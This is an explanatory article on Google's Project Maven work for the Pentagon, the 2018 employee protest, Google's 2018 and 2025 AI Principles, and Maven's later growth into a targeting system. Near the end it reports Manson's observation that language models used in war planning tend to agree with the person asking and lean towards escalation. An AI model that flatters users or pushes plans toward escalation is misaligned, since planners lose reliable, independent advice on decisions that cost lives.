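# Wired's reporting on Google, Project Maven and tech workers' protests over military AI

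## The Project Maven contract and the 2018 protest at Google

The United States Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, starting with drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Most of Google's staff learned of the work only in early 2018. Thousands of them then signed a letter against it, about a dozen resigned, and in June Google decided not to renew the contract.

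Wired is an American magazine that covers technology and its effects on business, politics and culture. The descriptions of its articles here come from other publications. Other outlets broke the main stories of the Maven dispute. Gizmodo, a technology news site, disclosed the contract and later the resignations; the New York Times made the employees' letter public; and The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained Google's internal emails about the deal. Wired published its long account of the period in August 2019, in a cover story on three years of conflict inside Google.

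### Why the Pentagon wanted object recognition

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded Project Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted to turn the Pentagon's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence quickly. He gave the team the narrow first task of providing software to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State.

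Drones were recording far more video than people could watch. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer whom Work put in charge, complained that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks related to the footage, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Analysts typically typed what they spotted into a spreadsheet by hand. Gregory Allen (2017), a defence analyst, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team working around the clock could make use of only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody ever looked at most of the rest.

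Allen wrote that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars in drone footage seemed to fit, but Shanahan presented it as a first step. In the same 2017 interview, he listed targeting, logistics, and command and control among the uses he expected to want, and he talked of showing early wins before starting to "open Pandora's box".

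The project's central technique was object recognition, which is software that finds and labels things such as vehicles or buildings in images. People train the software to recognise trucks by marking them by hand in a large set of images, rather than by writing a rule for what a truck looks like. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, then predicts the labels, and a training procedure compares each prediction with the human answer and adjusts the settings to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can classify an unfamiliar object by its resemblance to familiar ones, as C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) explained. On drone video, the trained network labels possible trucks and buildings, and an analyst checks the result.

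Most of the work is labelling images. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 for Maven, Allen reported, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different at each altitude, angle and image resolution. The first version covered 38 classes of object. Col. Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Analysts began using the first algorithms on real missions against Islamic State in early December, a little over six months after the team received funding. Allen called this an incredible success and mentioned strong praise from users, but gave no error rates.

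### What Google supplied

Google won its share of the work in September 2017, after what Aileen Black, one of its defence sales staff, called a five-month race among the big AI companies. The contract went through ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. These details come from emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, worried about what would happen if the media picked up the idea that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Black thought the news would get out anyway and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms, but Google made no announcement.

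The contract became public on 6 March 2018, when Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" for object recognition on unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is Google's free, open-source software for building machine-learning models, and an API is the set of commands through which another program uses it. Anyone can download TensorFlow, so the Pentagon did not need Google's permission.

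That statement didn't mention the work Google's engineers were doing for the project. An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained shows that a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. A week earlier, Shanahan had met 50 members of the project team at a Google lab. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects. The toolkit was free, so the Pentagon was evidently paying for a custom system and the people who could build it.

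### The protest, February to June 2018

Several senior engineers took their concerns about Maven to management before most of the company knew about the project, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune report based on interviews with 32 current and former employees. The wider argument began in late February 2018, when word of the project spread. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had campaigned inside the company before, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to a New York Times Magazine passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill.

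In March the subject came up at TGIF, Google's weekly all-hands meeting. An employee said she had left a job at the Department of Defense to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told her that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Kowitt observed that this answer might have been enough at some companies, but not at Google. Organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at TGIF every week. They handed out stickers, made mocking memes and kept count of the people who quit. A few employees refused to interview job candidates.

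The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition against autonomous weapons, wrote to Google on 12 March asking it to explain its involvement in Project Maven. The campaign quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had said at the World Economic Forum that January that countries "need to demilitarize AI".

The employees addressed their letter to Pichai, and South Asia Citizens Wire (2018) reprinted it in full under the title *USA*. The letter opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". The signatories demanded that Google cancel Project Maven at once, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. When *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on the letter in the New York Times on 4 April, it had more than 3,100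 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The count was close to 4,000 by mid-May and eventually reached nearly 5,000.

A Google spokesman objected that most of the early signatures came before the company had a chance to explain itself, according to the Times extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may be true of the first 3,100, but it cannot account for the more than a thousand added after Google had explained itself to staff and the press.

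In May, Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported about a dozen resignations, which the site called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those leaving objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, while others were angrier about how executives had handled the matter. In March a spokesperson had spoken of drafting "policies and safeguards" for machine learning, and staff had expected an update within weeks, but no policy had appeared. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, was one of the few to speak under her own name. She told Kowitt, "It was such a betrayal," and said that her work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

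Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract.

### How many people resigned, and what the contract was worth

The better figure for the number of employees who resigned over Maven is about a dozen, though some accounts say "dozens". Gizmodo's reporters spoke to several of the people who were leaving, and on 1 June The Intercept still reported "nearly a dozen". The higher figure appears in a Gizmodo summary that the site's illustrator, Cooke, reproduced in *Google's Controversial Pentagon Drone Program*, and in a June 2018 article from the left-wing magazine Jacobin, circulated on the Nexa mailing list (2018). Neither passage gives names, dates or a tally. More people may well have left over Maven after May. The organisers' own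 count would settle it, but Kowitt mentions that count without giving a number.

The money is harder to pin down, because the published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract, as Greene described it to staff | The New York Times, cited by The Intercept |
| $15 million | Google's share over 18 months | Black's email of September 2017 |
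| $25–30 million | The "total deal" | The same email |
| $250 million a year | Expected spending as the programme grew | The same email |

The Intercept presented the last figure as revenue that Google expected. Black's words were "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", which could equally mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, with Google competing for part of it. That reading is plausible given the project's scale. Allen put Maven's initial cost at about $70 million, and the Pentagon added $100 million in the month after the contract became public.

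The best estimate of what Google had signed for is $15 million, and $250 million a year is a forecast of uncertain scope. Greene's figure of "only" $9 million was lower than the one in the company's own email, and The Intercept's report does not explain the gap. Her figure also left out much of the reason Google wanted the work. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, for which a single contract, known as JEDI, was worth $10 billion over ten years. She added that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". The sales team hoped Maven would lead to more military business, as some employees suspected.

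### The case against the contract and the case for it

Greene had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. Google was building the system for a military, they said, and would have little say over how it was used after delivery. They also argued that a company with billions of users worldwide could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer. Some of Google's foreign staff were unmoved when managers spoke of supporting "our" military.

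Pentagon officials had given this argument a good deal of support. Shanahan named targeting as a future use before Google joined. Cukor said in July 2017 that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Even Allen, who admired the programme, pointed out that the footage in which software counts cars can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be a lawful target.

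Academic critics took the argument further in *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published and 1,179 people had signed by late June 2018. They were concerned about "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because their observed behaviour fits a pattern, not because of anything they are known to have done. More accurate image recognition does not help if the pattern is a bad guide to who is a combatant. The critics also expected human review to decline, because commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce it or drop it. The Pentagon already had plans to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones.

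Management's case began with what the software did at the time, which was to flag images for a person to review. A Google spokesperson said the purpose was to save lives and spare people very tedious work. The humanitarian argument is serious, since an exhausted analyst who misreads a video feed can contribute to a bystander's death. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018), in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, noted that better analysis of drone imagery could reduce civilian casualties, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to give up on AI if Google pulled out. Gizmodo raised a related problem for the protesters, which was that the software was open source, so the military could keep using it without Google's help. Cukor had also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

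The two sides largely agreed about what Maven did in early 2018, but disagreed about whether a supplier is responsible for later uses in which its customer has already announced an interest. The employees had the stronger argument on that point, because "non-offensive" described the current product and Google had published nothing that would hold the Pentagon to it. Management had a stronger argument about consequences, since Google's departure was unlikely to stop the programme. But the letter's signatories wanted Google to have no part in the work, and they could hold that position even if they fully expected another company to step in.

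### Wired's account of the conflict inside Google

Wired was already reporting on discontent at Google before the Maven contract became public. In July 2017 an engineer named James Damore posted an internal memo arguing that biological differences explained why few women worked in the industry, and Google fired him. His sympathisers then leaked comments by Fong-Jones and other diversity advocates to right-wing news sites, and harassment and violent threats followed. Kowitt recounts that Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former employees described the leaks and harassment to Wired in January 2018, after concluding that management would not act without press pressure.

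Talking to a reporter without permission broke a strong taboo at Google, and members of the group defended themselves in an internal post. They distinguished between discussing working conditions, which labour law protects, and leaking information about products, which they still thought wrong. By that standard, the leak about Maven two months later was wrong. Fong-Jones followed the rule herself, since her post about Maven was internal.

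Tiku (2019) gave the longer treatment in *Three Years of Misery Inside Google, the Happiest Company in Tech*, which the article directory Longform summarised as a story of sexual harassment, hate speech and employee walkouts. Two blogs quoted different parts of it. Pixel Envy's *In Pursuit of Increased and Diversified Revenue Streams, Google's Internal Culture Eroded* reproduced a passage on staff anger at President Trump's travel ban, and Boing Boing's *Deep look at the Googler Uprising, drawing on insider interviews* (2019) quoted one on the conservative backlash over Damore.

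Nitasha Tiku discussed her findings in a radio interview, Marketplace's *Wired gets the tea on three years of struggle at Google* (2019). Asked when tensions with staff become a business risk, she said they distract a company, as managers make small changes to avoid bad press while competing with Amazon, Facebook and many start-ups. She added that this was how Google's leaders saw it, and she did not estimate how much the distraction hurt the business. She thought staff had taken their disputes outside the company because they had decided that "Google isn't listening".

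The largest of those outside protests was over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not Maven, although some accounts merge the two. On 1 November 2018, five months after Google had announced its decision on the Pentagon contract, 20,000 employees in 50 cities walked out. They were responding to a New York Times report that Google had paid Andy Rubin, a former executive, $90 million on his departure despite a misconduct accusation that it considered credible. Rubin disputed the report. The Maven protest had no comparable walkout; employees protested through a letter, meetings and resignations. Some people were active in both protests, notably Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, and Kowitt found that the two shared a grievance over the secrecy of management's decisions.

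Tiku predicted that open conflict was "the new normal" at Google. Executives had told her that they would not close the internal forums because debate was too central to the culture. She expected a revolt if they tried, though she said they might look for gentler ways to influence the discussion. Continued protest also depended on people willing to lead it, and by then Google was losing them. Marketplace noted that only a few of the walkout's organisers still worked there, and Whittaker had left the month before, alleging retaliation, which Google denied. Yet in the week of the interview, employees started a new petition against bidding for a cloud contract with US Customs and Border Protection, and it soon had about 800 supporters.

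## Google's withdrawal and its AI Principles, 2018 to 2025

Google's work on Project Maven continued after Diane Greene told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract. Harwell (2018) reported in the Washington Post article *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections* that the 18-month agreement would expire the following March. The Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) put the expiry at the end of 2019, but an 18-month agreement starting in September 2017 would expire in March 2019.

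Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. The same day, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google "honors its contracts" and would meet its obligations, but would not pursue further Maven work. She described the project as "low-res object identification" with the overarching intent of saving lives. She also conceded that Google could not control "all downstream uses of our technology", which was much the same reason that employees who signed the letter against Maven had given for not building the system.

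After its contract ended, Google would no longer build Maven's object recognition, but it would still supply computing for the project. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. He described this as a "basic compute service" that did not include Google's AI products. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

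### What Google said it would not build

In the principles, Google set out seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. It then listed four kinds of application for which it would "not design or deploy" AI:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
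- Weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
- Surveillance tools, if they collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Anything meant for a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. GeekWire, a technology news site, joked that some of the exclusions had caveats "large enough to drive an autonomous tank through". GeekWire also expected the principles to rule Google out of the JEDI cloud contract if a single supplier also had to support troops in battle. Google dropped out of the bidding, but a spokesperson said it would have offered "a compelling solution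 for portions of it" had the Pentagon divided the work, according to ITPro's *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project*.

### Would the principles have barred Project Maven?

Software that labels vehicles in drone video is a good test of the wording because Google had just been building it. Its principal purpose is to sort footage, and injury is at most a later result of some of that sorting. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that it was unclear which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covered. But the clause also includes the words "or implementation", which seem to extend it to how a customer uses a tool. If the Pentagon used the labels mainly to choose targets, the clause could apply to software that its makers had meant for counting cars. Google might learn of that use only after delivery, if at all.

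Whether the software would "directly facilitate injury" depends on how much happens between a label and an attack. In Maven, an analyst checked the label, and the software did not order strikes. Writing for C4ISRNET, Kelsey Atherton thought Google's rule would almost certainly allow image analysis that helped a patrol avoid an ambush, but would clearly forbid using the same analysis to find when an enemy camp was short of guards so that troops could attack it then.

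He applied the same reasoning to whole theatres of war, writing that the long-term surveillance behind targeted killings over Afghanistan was probably out of bounds, while the same technology might be permissible over Iraq in the fight against Islamic State. The two cases differ less than this suggests, since the United States was also bombing Islamic State in Iraq. But because the software would be identical in both places, a reviewer at Google would have to judge the military operation, about which a supplier may know very little. Google also did not specify which "internationally accepted norms" it meant for surveillance, and Kelleher noted that the United States was rewriting many norms at the time.

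Maven fits less well with another part of the document. For technologies with many uses, Google promised to consider how easily someone could adapt them to a harmful one, and whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom solution. Vehicle recognition is easy to adapt to targeting, and Google's engineers were tailoring the system to the military's needs. The distinction between general and custom work probably also explains why the reviewers could accept plain cloud servers in 2019.

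Read literally, the four exclusions would probably not have barred Maven as it stood in early 2018, though a cautious reviewer would have had good grounds to refuse it. Google alone would have made the decision. In a summary of its review process, Google described internal reviewers who applied precedents much as courts do, and a council of senior executives who decided cases that might affect several products.

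### The Pentagon's case for cooperation

Google's withdrawal caused frustration, distress and some anger inside the Pentagon, five people told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. An internal memo sent to about 50 defence officials on 28 June 2018 warned, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." Officials' concerns extended beyond this one small programme, because the best AI engineers worked for technology companies and could refuse to help. Gen. Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, said that dissent "is part of being an American" but feared that other companies would now stay away, according to Axios' *What we're reading*.

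Robert Work, who had founded Maven and since left government, said more bluntly that Google was creating a "moral hazard" for itself and its employees, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* quoted him as saying that his team had deliberately begun with "the absolute least objectionable thing". Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reported that he acknowledged that analysing the video might help American forces find and kill terrorists, but argued that it could also prevent terrorist attacks and mistaken strikes. Work's view of what the software might lead to was closer to the protesters' view than to that of Google's spokesperson, who had called the technology "non-offensive".

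Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whatever Google did, and that less capable engineers would build a worse product whose mistakes could put soldiers in danger. This is the Pentagon's best argument, because it holds even for someone who dislikes the programme. How much it applied to Maven depends on how good Google's possible replacements were. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work, but their offers are little evidence of whether they could do it as well as Google.

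Officials also accused Google of inconsistency over China. Gen. Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in November 2018 that sharing intellectual property with the Chinese amounted to sharing it with their military, and that he had "a hard time" with companies that did so but would not work for the US military. Google had been experimenting with a censored search service for China, though Pichai told Congress in December that the company had no plans to launch it. The criticism may be fair when applied to Google's management, but it does not address the objections of employees who opposed Maven itself.

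Shanahan, Maven's first director, put more of the blame on secrecy. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted him as saying, "We lost the narrative very quickly." He insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project" and attributed much of the public misunderstanding to Google's reluctance to discuss its role. Google was reluctant, but the contract had also restricted publicity.

The Pentagon responded partly by asking the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel whose members included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to recommend principles for how the military should and should not use AI. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, called the critics' concerns "really valid and legitimate". He did not expect the board to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons. That policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining the phrase, so it left at least as much to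 interpretation as Google's principles did.

### The rewriting of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of AI applications that it had said it would not pursue. A PDF of the 2018 text, Google's *AI Principles*, had allowed for changes by warning at the end that "this list may evolve". Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new version in a blog post about the company's annual report on responsible AI, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that the principles would now focus on "three core tenets", namely bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, but did not mention the deletion.

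The table compares each of the old exclusions with the nearest wording in the 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles*.

| Excluded in 2018 | Nearest equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons and technologies that directly facilitate injury | None |
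| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, beyond a general commitment to "privacy and security" |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence "to align with" widely accepted principles of both |

The rule on overall harm changed least, because it had always involved weighing benefits against risks. The 2025 text also lets Google approve a weapon by deciding that it would do more good than harm, which the 2018 weapons rule did not allow.

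Hassabis and Manyika pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Walker, by then chief legal officer, told a staff meeting that "a lot has changed since 2018", according to HR Grapevine (2025), a trade publication. Employees had submitted more than 190 questions.

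Hassabis expanded on these reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that powerful models were now widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he gave defence against cyber and biological attacks as an example of how Google could help. But Google had said in 2018 that it would continue to work on cybersecurity, and the four exclusions did not rule out defending people against a biological attack. His examples are good reasons to work with governments, but they do not explain why Google needed to remove the weapons clause.

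Commercial and political pressures may explain more. In the Washington Post, Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* observed that the old restrictions had made Google an outlier among leading AI developers. In late 2024 OpenAI had agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, a weapons maker, and Anthropic had joined Palantir, a defence software firm, to offer its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing is suggestive, but Google's executives cited neither pressure as a reason.

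The reversal also affected a promise Google had made when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The terms of the purchase ruled out military use of the laboratory's technology. Tiku and De Vynck reported that Hassabis had described this condition in a 2015 interview, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) gave the same account in Time. Perrigo wrote that Google now sold DeepMind's AI to militaries including those of the United States and Israel, and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. Hassabis replied, "No, I don't think so." He did not dispute that the pledge had existed, but argued that the world had become "a much more dangerous place".

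### Wired's report and the objections

Wired published its article on the day of the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, described it the next day in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). According to EPIC, Wired reported that Google had replaced its principles with vague language that would allow sensitive uses of AI, including in military weapons and surveillance. "Vague" may be EPIC's own word, since the group was criticising the decision.

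Two other outlets documented the deletion with their own evidence. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old page. For the Washington Post, Tiku and De Vynck used an Internet Archive copy, which showed that the list had still been up the previous Thursday. Tiku had written Wired's 2019 cover story on Google.

Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public", according to Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'*. The union issued the same comment as a press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025). Koul also said staff had long felt that Google "should not be in the business of war", the phrase from the 2018 letter.

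Former employees disagreed about how much Google had given up. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led its ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California at San Diego, saw less of a change and spoke to the Post of "the emptiness of Google's promises". She said that the original principles had also promised respect for international law and human rights, but that the US government routinely broke those limits.

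Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* took a position between the two. The organisation was unsure how far Google had followed the old principles, but pointed out that workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. It overstated the old surveillance rule as a ban on AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, when Google had excluded only surveillance that broke international norms. Its main argument, which does not depend on that detail, was that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law because a company can drop its own prohibitions overnight. Workers lost a practical means of objecting, because the weapons pledge was no longer on Google's website when the company made its 2026 agreement on classified military work, as Fortune (2026) noted.

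Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February 2025 (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Their letter cited the Wired article by Paresh Dave and Caroline Haskins for the concerns of current and former employees, and Tom Simonite's November 2021 Wired article, "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon", for the origin of the principles. The senators gave Pichai until 7 March to explain the deletion and to say whether Google was developing, or had already deployed, any AI product that could count as a weapon.

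## What Project Maven became after Google left

Project Maven kept using Google's object recognition algorithms after Google's contract ended in 2019. The algorithms had supported American operations in Afghanistan under the contract, and another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes these details from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which was published in March 2026 and excerpted in Wired.

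Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed more than 200 of the programme's insiders and opponents. Col. Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, spoke to her every Friday for a year. Kraus praised her neutrality but thought readers might wonder whether she was sometimes given a curated view.

### How Palantir replaced Google

Cukor had wanted much more from Google than labelled video. He hoped the company would build "a kind of Google Earth for war", as Manson put it in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). This digital map would let an officer click on an object that the software had found, take its coordinates and attack it.

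When Google decided not to renew its contract, Cukor rang Aki Jain, an early engineer at Palantir, and flew out to pitch the same idea. Palantir's software combines and analyses data from many sources, and the company at first did not want to build only a display for other people's analysis. Cukor persuaded it, and over about six months, in competition with other organisations, it developed the pilot that became the Maven Smart System.

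Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, whose software he had helped bring to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. He denies it, and Manson understands that nobody upheld a complaint. She established that he spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights, and she thinks he always expected the company to win. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, but one member of the team told her that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

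Palantir was one of several companies that replaced Google on Maven. Amazon and Microsoft also work on the project, and the Maven Smart System now draws on more than 50 companies, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a Breaking Defense extract from Manson's book.

### From labelled video to targets

Maven's first algorithms worked badly. Manson found that special operators in Somalia considered the software useless and disconnected it, although Allen had called the 2017 deployment an incredible success. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so a label flickered on and off as the algorithm recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The team sent someone who understood drone analysts' work to help adjust the software. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

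During a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. But Kraus reported that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020, and used it to help Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022. The algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, so the Americans had contractors retrain them overnight, using images of the armoured column heading for Kyiv. The corps then sent the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid implying that the United States had joined the war. Each point typically gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

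### What an operator does with the system

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described the demonstration. Combined with earlier accounts of the software, it gives this sequence:

1. The system combines data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024. Stanley said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems.
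2. Object recognition searches the images and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.
3. An operator approves or rejects each possible target. A few clicks turn an approved object into an entry in a workflow, where staff can rank targets by priority.
4. The software suggests how to attack, taking account of which weapons are near, which suit the task and how long an aircraft would need to arrive. An officer chooses one of the options.
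5. The system sends the decision to the unit or weapon that will carry it out. In an exercise in early 2023, Maven passed target data through an air operations centre, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on a training target.

A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched the demonstration would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East. Commanders still make the final decision to strike, but the software has taken over some of the work leading up to it. The developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points at which people took part in a decision. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 found that computers were replacing people at three of them, and that a person was becoming a supervisor at one.

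The value of the remaining human checks depends on how carefully people make them. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." In *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, a review of Manson's book, former intelligence officer Pollard warned that someone can formally remain in the loop while in practice becoming "a validator" of the machine's work. Pollard doubted that this made Maven a weapons system. Gen. Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson that Maven was one, and that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

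### Chatbots in war planning

Wired's other main piece on Maven in 2026, by Caroline Haskins, covered Palantir's demonstrations of chatbots in war planning. Chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions or draft documents. The Maven software includes tools that let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants with access to military data.

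Language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, whereas object recognition finds targets in images, Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way in the 2026 war with Iran. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

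Manson noted that language models tend to agree with the person asking, and several studies have found that they lean towards escalation. These tendencies are a particular problem in planning, because an analyst can check a vehicle label against the picture but has no comparable way to check a plan before anyone carries it out.

### How fast is it, and in which wars?

The Pentagon has credited Maven with helping to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and with locating hostile vessels in the Red Sea. Its largest known use came in the Iran war, when Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley later said that Maven had helped the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

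Some of the best-known claims about Maven's speed come from much smaller settings. One targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes, but this wasn't measured in a timed trial. In an exercise, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The saving may be large, but the ratio of one to a hundred probably overstates it, because an exercise doesn't reproduce the confusion of an invasion.

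An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images and runs part of Maven, told Manson that the United States had once been able to hit fewer than 100 targets a day. The official said computer vision had raised that number to 1,000, and adding language models had raised it to 5,000.

These are claims about capacity. The 13,000 targets in Iran average about 340 a day, and even the first day's total was a fifth of the official's highest figure. The supply of missiles, aircraft and worthwhile targets presumably limits a campaign too. Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, but Manson cautioned that the 1,000 strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

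### Accuracy and civilian harm

These figures don't show whether the targets were the right ones. The error rate Kraus reported dates from Maven's early years, and the software has changed a great deal since then. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance as one of its aims, not as a test result.

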